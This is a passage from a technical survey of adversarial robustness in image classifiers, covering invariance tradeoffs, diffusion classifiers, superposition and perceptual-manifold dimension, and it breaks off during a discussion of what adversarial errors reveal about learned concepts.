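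The invertible design is not the cause, since a gradient-based search found similar images for a ResNet-152, with approximately matching scores. The invertible network's ImageNet error of 29.5% was also close to a ResNet-18's 30.4%.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy. Let $z_s$ be the class scores and $z_n$ the unused values. An invertible network loses no information, so the total information about the label $y$ splits into two parts:

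$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Cross-entropy training raises the first term. When the scores already determine the label on the training data, the second term is zero, even if $z_n$ alone would also determine it. On MNIST, a second classifier given only the unused values $z_n$ was more accurate than the original one. The network had therefore kept information about the label in $z_n$, but training had not led it to use that information for classification.

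Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$ and trains the network to make that classifier fail, which pushes information about the class into the scores. They tested it on handwritten digits, using training images with an added clue that indicated the class. The clue was the position of a single pixel in one version and the type of background texture in the other. The test images lacked the pixel in the first version and had random textures in the second. The table gives error rates on these test images.

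| Clue in the training images | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The 38% improvement that the paper highlights compares the last column with the first, so it includes the effect of changing the network. On the same network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 percentage points. This loss also included a term that fits a probability distribution to the unused values, so the second classifier may not account for all of this gain. These tests remove a clue that the network relied on and do not measure resistance to small perturbations.

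### Resisting small changes and noticing meaningful ones

Training a network to resist perturbations can increase its excessive invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small edits to MNIST digits that change which digit people see. For each digit, their program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within the perturbation budget. They also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand.

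One of the tested models was proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under every change within this budget. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade digits. The proof is correct, but the 87% measures accuracy only if the original label is still correct after the change.

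Because the models in this comparison differed in design as well as robustness, Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks adversarially with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people about digits whose label had changed. At an attack budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, and a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none.

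The conflict arises because pixel distance does not match human judgement. Suppose the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, while a change of size 0.4 only thickens the 3's strokes. A model whose answer stays fixed for changes up to 0.4 labels the 5 as a 3, and a model robust only to changes below 0.3 may misread the thicker 3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as the classification task, because copying the label of the nearest example would then always give the right answer.

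These budgets are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the conflict is milder for photographs. But it already appears in the attacked photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* also cites evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on other networks.

The data also contribute to excessive invariance. MNIST's digits are centred and upright, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite number of such digits might not include the ones they altered. A model can therefore rely on a feature that predicts the class in MNIST and survives large perturbations but does not define the digit. When they also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations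 still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Classifiers that model how images arise

The networks discussed so far are mostly discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is given each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and uses Bayes' theorem to find the most probable class. It has to model the whole image, so it might be less likely to rely on a single feature. Richardson and Weiss's Bayes classifiers were generative and used exactly correct models of the classes.

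For photographs, the best-known recent versions use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. The classifier adds noise $n$ to an image, estimates that noise once for each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \ \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\big\|\hat{n}(x_t, t, y) - n\big\|^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, and $\hat{n}$ is the model's estimate. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested this classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also tested a version that first cleans the image by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make it more probable under the diffusion model.

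| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC (earlier generative classifier) | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JEM (earlier generative classifier) | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarially trained for L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

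The plain diffusion classifier reached 35.9% accuracy under attack without adversarial training, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 networks score about 0%. The cleaning step raised this to 75.7%, and it brought an ordinary classifier to nearly the same level. A generative objective alone is not enough for robustness. SBGC uses a closely related model but computes the probabilities differently, and the attack fooled it every time.

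Chen, Dong and colleagues calculated that a diffusion model used as a classifier would have 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 if it had the lowest possible loss on a set of images that includes the test images. Such a classifier in effect compares each attacked image with a stored copy of the original, and it succeeds because images of different classes are far apart, as in Yang and colleagues' argument. The calculation does not show that a model trained on other images would be robust.

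### Randomness and stronger attacks

Diffusion-based defences are hard to evaluate because many use random noise when they process an image. An attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the defence then uses another, so a weak attack can make the defence look strong. Purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it, has lost much of its apparent robustness for this reason. Chen, Dong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the purification defence DiffPure from 71.3% to 44.5% by computing exact gradients and averaging them over several draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purification improves CIFAR-10 robustness by only about 24% once the random draws are fixed.

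*DiffBreak* adds that testing each attacked image only once is too lenient, because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If each submission has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds 97% of the time. The paper reports that purification's robustness collapses under repeated submissions and correct gradients.

The 75.7% result for the diffusion classifier with cleaning has been tested less thoroughly. Chen, Dong and colleagues measured much less randomness in its gradients than in DiffPure's, but an exact-gradient attack on the full method needed too much memory, so they used an approximation. On a shortened version with one cleaning step instead of five, the exact attack left 69.5% accuracy and the approximate one 69.9%. This close agreement is encouraging, but 75.7% is still an upper bound from the designers' own attacks.

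An attack that slightly warps the image reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 2.9%, while the plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55% both with and without the attack. The unchanged score may mean that the attack never worked properly on this classifier.

A mathematical guarantee avoids the question of whether an attack was strong enough. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If at least a share $q$ of the copies receive that answer, no perturbation with an L2 size below

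$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can change it. This is the counterpart of Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error. With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99% agreement, the guaranteed distance is 0.58.

On CIFAR-10, this method guarantees correct answers for 82.2% of images at an L2 budget of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. Without averaging over noisy copies, the mean guaranteed distance is only 0.156. An earlier method used a diffusion model to remove the noise and an ordinary network to classify the result. Its figures were 4 to 6 percentage points lower, so most of the guarantee does not depend on generative classification. The guarantee does not cover the usual L-infinity budget, which allows larger L2 changes.

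### Which part of generative training helps

The internal features of a diffusion model may be useful even if another network makes the decision. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that small classifiers that read the features of an unmodified diffusion model gain some robustness with little additional training, though less than the best adversarially trained networks have. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found that the accuracy of this method falls substantially when the attack accounts for randomness. With the noise fixed, the features were more robust than those of an ordinary network against small perturbations, but fell well short of adversarial training against larger ones. Both clean and robust accuracy improved when Huang and colleagues combined adversarial training with a reward for similarity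 to the diffusion features.

Some objectives based on reconstructing images lack this benefit. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images were less robust after adversarial training than networks pretrained with labels. That work attributed the lower robustness to reliance on fine detail, whereas the diffusion features depended less on it.

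Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compared generative classifiers on unfamiliar images that had not been adversarially altered. Their classifier turns an image into a sequence of codes and predicts the codes from coarse to fine. On 100 ImageNet classes, it had 89.3% accuracy on photographs, about the same as a diffusion classifier's 90.3%. On sketches of the same classes, its accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier. They conclude that the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than being generative.

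The compared models differed in more than their training objective. Converting images to codes adds its own sensitivity to small changes, and in one example a barely visible change altered 69% of the codes. SBGC failed completely under attack, which also suggests that training on noise is not enough to make a model resist small perturbations.

Generative models can also be excessively invariant. Tramèr and colleagues tested Binary-ABS, a generative digit classifier that had 60% robust accuracy against the original labels at a budget of 0.4. On automatically altered digits that people had relabelled at that budget, it agreed with the new labels only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary network.

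### Training one layer at a time

Ordinary training computes an error at the output and sends it back through all the layers, a method called backpropagation. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, argue that this produces fragile internal representations. They instead trained each layer separately, from first to last, and froze it before starting the next. The loss for each layer is

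$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta L_{\text{CE}}.$$

Here $d_F$ measures the distances between the layer's responses to examples of different classes, and $d_B$ measures the distances within classes. The target ratio $\alpha$ is slightly above 1. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss of a temporary classifier with fixed random weights, and $\beta$ sets how much this loss counts.

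The resulting networks were about as accurate on clean images as networks trained by backpropagation, and their accuracy fell more slowly under attack. Classifiers that read the deeper layers were the most robust.

The evidence is limited to small networks. The main experiments used three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 28 by 28 pixels. The attacks were random noise and the one-step fast gradient sign method, which is usually weaker than PGD. Ren and colleagues changed both the loss and the training procedure, so the loss term that controls distances may be responsible for the improvement. Training a network by backpropagation with the same distance term would separate the two explanations.

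### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Early comparisons suggested that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but the two were often trained differently. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size on ImageNet under matched conditions. The transformer was more robust, but the difference disappeared when they replaced the ResNet's ReLU units with the smoother activation function that transformers use.

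The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also differ little in robustness across architectures. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer was only about one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack than Bartoldson and colleagues' convolutional network, and the two also differed in size and training. A modified convolutional design raised an earlier record only from 70.69% to 71.07%. These differences are far smaller than the effect of adversarial training.

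Transformers have a clearer advantage on some unfamiliar images, although differences in model size complicate the comparison. In Chen, Inouye and Gao's tests, the transformer ViT-B/16 recognised 52.0% of sketches and ResNet-50 45.5%, but the transformer used four times as much computation per image. The larger ResNet-101 recognised 50.3%. The test had about 1,000 sketches, so the remaining gap of 1.7 percentage points could be due to chance.

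On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, the transformer scored 21.7% and the ResNet-50 scored 2.0%. The test is unfair to the ResNet-50 because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks classify objects by shape or by texture. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias, the percentage of answers matching the shape among those matching either the shape or the texture, was about 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50.

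The ResNet-50's texture bias was not an inevitable result of its architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%. Texture no longer predicted the class in those pictures, so the network had to use other features.

Very large transformers have come closer to people's shape bias without training on repainted images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) report a shape bias of 87%. Their model was far larger than Geirhos and colleagues' networks and learned from billions of images instead of about a million, so the result cannot be credited to the transformer design alone.

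In models that answer questions about images, the wording of the prompt also affects shape bias. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, varied it between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt.

Shape bias and resistance to small perturbations are different measurements. Tests of shape bias use images with two large, visible cues and record which one the model follows. Tests of resistance search for the most harmful small change to a particular image, which can be a faint pattern that disrupts the model's detection of shape. Chen, Inouye and Gao cite research that found a human-like shape bias in diffusion classifiers, but the plain diffusion classifier in Chen, Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests still lost more than half of its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

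## Measurements inside trained networks

Some researchers have looked beyond a network's inputs and outputs to its activations, the numbers it computes in between, to find out how a small change to the pixels grows into a wrong answer. One proposal is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so small changes to many features can add up to a large change in an unrelated one.

### Features that share dimensions

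Suppose that a layer represents each feature as a direction. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ in an input and its direction is $v_i$, a vector of length 1, the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Later layers can read feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto its direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this reading as

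$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its strength times its overlap with feature $j$. Perpendicular directions have no overlap, but a layer has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions is in superposition, and some of its features must overlap.

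Superposition does little harm on natural inputs because most features are absent from any given input. The few interference terms are small and partly cancel. A network can remove the rest by subtracting a small constant from each reading and setting negative results to zero. An attacker can defeat this by slightly activating many features whose interference pushes one reading in the same direction.

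For example, suppose 100 inputs each control one feature, and each of these features has an overlap of 0.1 with an unrelated one. If an attacker changes every input by 0.05, choosing the signs so that the effects add, the unrelated feature's reading moves by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. With random signs, the typical shift is only 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation uses the same arithmetic but doesn't cover why training would give so many inputs a small influence on the output. Superposition would explain this influence as a side effect of features sharing space.

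How much the attacker gains from the overlaps depends on the norm. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.05, changing only the unrelated feature's own input could move its reading by at most 0.05, so the overlaps make the attack 11 times as strong. But the 100 changes have a total L2 size of 0.5. With that L2 budget, an attacker could move the reading by 0.5 through the feature's own input alone, and by at most 0.71 using all 101 inputs.

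More generally, if $n$ features share $m$ dimensions as evenly as possible, overlap multiplies the effect of an L2 attack by $\sqrt{n/m}$, so four features per dimension only double it. Doubling is far too little to explain how Fawzi and colleagues fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with tiny perturbations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that the effect can build up across layers, because each layer passes its disturbed features to the next. Ten layers that each doubled the effect would multiply it by about 1,000, though a single perturbation is unlikely to achieve the full doubling at every layer.

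### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis tested for a causal link in a small network where they could measure superposition exactly. The network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The task has no classes, so they measured fragility by how much a small perturbation, with 10% of the average input's length, increased the reconstruction error.

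In this model, the data determine how many features the network stores. The network avoids superposition if every feature is present in every input, because overlapping features would constantly interfere. It stores more features when they are rare, since they then seldom interfere. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in between 10% and 100% of inputs. Fragility rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the data also changed the test inputs, but they argue that this would have hidden the effect rather than produced it, because rarer features leave an attacker fewer active units to exploit.

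They then reversed the experiment by training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, the networks became less fragile and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Some networks were more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters too.

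Gorton and Lewis tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet18, but not whether superposition affects robustness, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a real network. Nobody has a complete list of the network's features either, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features in a long learned list, which should be harder when there is more superposition. With the same number of active features, autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

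Gorton and Lewis had no alternative hypothesis for this result, but Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features suggests one. If adversarial training leads a network to ignore these features, its activations may be simpler and easier to reconstruct, even if the features were fragile for reasons unrelated to overlap.

They also found that attacked images activate more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 features on clean images to 351 under PGD. An attack that works through many small overlaps should produce this kind of increase. But the autoencoder had learned only from clean images, so it may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activations.

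### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues studied superposition in a classification task with exact labels. Each input contains a few numbers that count as evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this evidence through $m$ dimensions, fewer than $k$. Because the rule also gives the correct label for attacked inputs, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

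An example with three classes in two dimensions shows how such an attack works. The directions for classes A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and an input has evidence of 0.7 for A, 1 for B and none for C. The network's scores are 0.7 for A, 1 for B and −0.21 for C, so it correctly classifies the input as B. If the attacker raises the evidence for C to 0.3, the scores become 0.91, 0.79 and 0.09, and the network classifies the input as A, even though the evidence for A has not changed and B still has the most evidence.

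The most efficient L2 attack from class $s$ to class $t$ changes each input $i$ in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction in which the input moves the activations and $w_c$ is the direction from which the network reads class $c$. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30.

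This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two scores points in exactly the predicted direction, whether or not features overlap. The close match does confirm that PGD finds nearly the best attack.

Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct label. With two dimensions, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Superposition is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples even when every label is correct.

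Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Feature averaging caused vulnerability without superposition in Li, Pan and colleagues' network, which had enough dimensions for all its clusters. Training with a separate label for each cluster made that network more robust, whereas adding classes made Stevinson and colleagues' narrow networks less robust. More detailed labels may therefore help only when a network has enough dimensions to keep the additional features apart.

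### Why attacks transfer

The attack formula depends only on the overlaps between feature directions, so if two networks arrange their features at the same angles, the same perturbation works best against both, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. To test whether this explains why attacks transfer between networks, Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

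When the inputs were independent, attacks made for one network fooled the other 5% of the time. The transfer rate rose to 33% when classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, and to 98% when the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to occur together. The networks' arrangements of features also became more alike from the first case to the third. Training separates features that often occur together because they would otherwise often interfere. This leaves essentially one good arrangement when correlations are strong, instead of the many equally good ones available when features are independent.

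The same mechanism could produce both kinds of adversarial example that Nakkiran and Ilyas and colleagues debated. Attacks would transfer between networks if the overlaps are determined by the data, and would fool only one network if the overlaps depend on its random initialization. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mechanism could also explain the relabelling experiment, if the perturbations weakly activate many features that are useful in their own right.

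Attacks can transfer without superposition, though. The shared perturbation in Frei and colleagues' theorem depends on the positions of the clusters rather than on a shortage of dimensions. Gorton and Lewis also conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition. If they are right, interference is unlikely to be the main reason why attacks made with adversarially trained networks transferred best in *Defense That Attacks*.

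### A narrow layer in an image classifier

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs and inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification. They checked whether overlaps between the class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

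On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Networks with different random initializations developed similar overlaps, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. These arrangements seem to reflect which classes a network confuses. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million images, accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement varied randomly from run to run.

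The high correlation is partly due to the design, because all ten scores in a two-dimensional layer depend on just two numbers. Changing one score therefore has to change the others in a pattern set by the overlaps. The correlation helps explain which scores an attack disturbs, but not why such a small change to the pixels disturbs them so much.

The robustness of these networks is more informative. The table gives their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and on images attacked with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

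| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy under attack does not follow clean accuracy, so fragility is not just a result of the network being weaker overall. But the same figures count against superposition in this layer as the main cause. Ten classes can fit into ten dimensions without overlapping, and the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12 as the layer widened. Yet accuracy under attack was 20% of clean accuracy in the narrowest network and 15% in the widest. If interference causes most of the fragility of these networks, it must happen in earlier layers, where nobody has a list of the features.

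On this account, capacity, data and objective all contribute to vulnerability. Too few dimensions force features to overlap. The data determine which features overlap and how rare each one is, and so how many are worth storing. Ordinary training penalises interference only on typical inputs, while adversarial training penalises it in the worst case. More photographs of the same kind would leave the features just as rare, so training would still favour packing them together. A larger network would have more dimensions, but it might use them to store more features.

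### Neurons with one main meaning

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from single neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups questioned this evidence in 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known examples, including one Cammarata had helped find.

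Those examples came from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the network design that mistook the panda for a gibbon. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had a clear meaning. When Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural components but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, each neuron represented a broader concept, such as cars in general, rather than a mix of unrelated ones. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis.

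Other results on language models are similar. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some mix meanings. Owen Lewis co-wrote both this last paper and the one that attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

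Neurons with clear meanings can still interfere with each other, because their output directions can overlap. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers take as input. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer, each layer has 1,536 such neurons but the running total has only 384 dimensions, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

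These studies also measured behaviour on ordinary text, where interference should be small anyway. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model, and its average loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little when they are uncoordinated, but an attack like the one on 100 inputs consists entirely of coordinated ones.

Larger language models also need more neurons for each token, or piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

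The findings weaken the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Gorton and Lewis rely on this idea to explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since an attack would have to act on many features that have nothing in common with its target. The findings also make the autoencoder error in ResNet18 harder to interpret. If a network's own neurons are already good features, the error of an autoencoder trained to find features may be a poor measure of how many are hidden.

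Comparing the old and new versions of InceptionV1 would be a more direct test. They have the same size and training data, but their last layers differ greatly in how mixed the neurons are. If the same attack fooled both versions equally easily, mixed neurons in that layer could not be an important cause of the model's fragility.

### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues also trace adversarial examples to geometry, but in the space of images instead of activations. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%:

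$$\{x \in [0,1]^d : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise, change it by gradient ascent to raise the probability of the class, and stop as soon as it passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

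$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others.

| Set of images for one class | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
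| Accepted by CLIP as "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image, so Salvatore and colleagues used a minimum score in place of the 90% probability. With full-size images, CLIP's participation ratio was above 135,000. A caption of random letters gave about the same figure as captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise.

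Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the set of images a network confidently calls cats extends in almost every direction, it comes close to every point in the space, so any picture of a dog would be near an image in that set. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that in the more robust networks, such sets had fewer dimensions and were farther from random images. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. They conclude that networks cannot become robust until the dimension of these sets is as low as that of human concepts.

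### What the dimension measures

In the usual mathematical sense, these sets always have the full 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is fragile or robust. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if an image has a probability above 90%, so does every image close enough to it, in any direction. Robustness depends on this full dimension, because a network that resists all changes of up to 8/255 must give the same label throughout a 3,072-dimensional cube around each photograph.

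The participation ratio instead describes where the samples end up, which depends on where they start. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples barely move from their starting points. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for this network. They also note that its samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

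If the search started from photographs, it would again move them very little, and the samples would have a participation ratio near that of photographs, about 10. The estimated dimension of the same set of accepted images would then be 10 or 3,060, depending on the starting images. The measurement does show that almost any noise image is a short step from one that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues checked the distances for one class, trucks, starting from photographs of other classes, and found them slightly shorter than from noise. These short distances are striking, but reporting them is close to restating that ordinary networks are fragile. The dimension and the distance are not independent tests of the theory, since both depend on how far the search has to move.

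Their geometric argument depends on the size of the set as well as its dimension. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with $k$ dimensions and an average radius of about $R$, placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{d-k}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{k/6} - R\right)^2.$$

With $d = 3{,}072$, a ten-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 510. A full-dimensional one with radius 0.1 is at about 507, so dimension has almost no effect on the distance if the set is small.

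A robust classifier can also have a set with a very high participation ratio. Suppose one class consists of all-black images and the other of all-white ones, and the network compares an image's average brightness with 0.5. If its confidence rises steeply around that point, brightening a noise image by about 0.01 per pixel is enough to make the network confidently classify it as white. The samples are still almost pure noise, with a participation ratio near 3,060. But the network is robust on black images, since a change of about 0.5 per pixel is needed before it classifies one as white. The participation ratio is high because the network has to put every image in one of its classes, even images that a person would put in neither.

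The relationship is also loose in real networks. One of the 18 has a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratio is 3,016 for "frog" and 1,397 for "dog". It gained much of its robustness while the ratio for at least one class stayed close to that of an ordinary network.

The 90% threshold may account for part of the correlation. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly. To reach 90%, the search has to produce an image that the network assigns to the class more confidently than most real examples. That takes more changes to the noise and leaves less of it in the samples, which lowers the participation ratio. In two cases, both with highly robust networks, the search failed for one of the classes. A threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence would separate this effect from robustness.

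The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, because people recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and through heavy noise as well as in ordinary photographs. If pixel values in CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, an even blend of these photographs and uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 54, and many of the animals would still be recognisable. With one part photograph to three parts noise, the ratio would be about 1,090. A fair comparison would start people from noise too and stop when they first saw a cat. The resulting ratio would probably be well above 10 but far below 3,060, since people don't see cats in nearly pure noise.

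The appearance of the samples provides some evidence that does not depend on counting dimensions. The samples look like noise for most networks and classes, but for a few classes of the most robust networks they look like horses, dogs or deer. Those classes have some of the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 307.

These measurements don't show whether the data, the objective or the network's capacity made the accepted sets so large. Ordinary training data contain no noise images, and the objective doesn't penalize confident predictions on them, so either could be responsible. Adversarial training could also make the sets smaller and the networks more robust without one causing the other. To test whether smaller sets improve robustness, researchers would have to shrink the sets in some other way, for example by training networks to make low-confidence predictions on noise, and then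 measure whether robustness around photographs improves.

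## What adversarial errors show about learned concepts

A network that confidently labels near-noise as a cat seems to have learned something other than what a cat looks like. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Davis (2024) worries that designers may believe they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set" of images. That set includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

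### From a wrong answer to a different rule

The reasoning behind this worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The intended concept gives the original input and the perturbed input the same label.
2. The model gives them different labels.
3. The difference remains after training on abundant, correctly labelled data.
4. Therefore, the model has learned a different rule, which agrees with the intended one on natural inputs.

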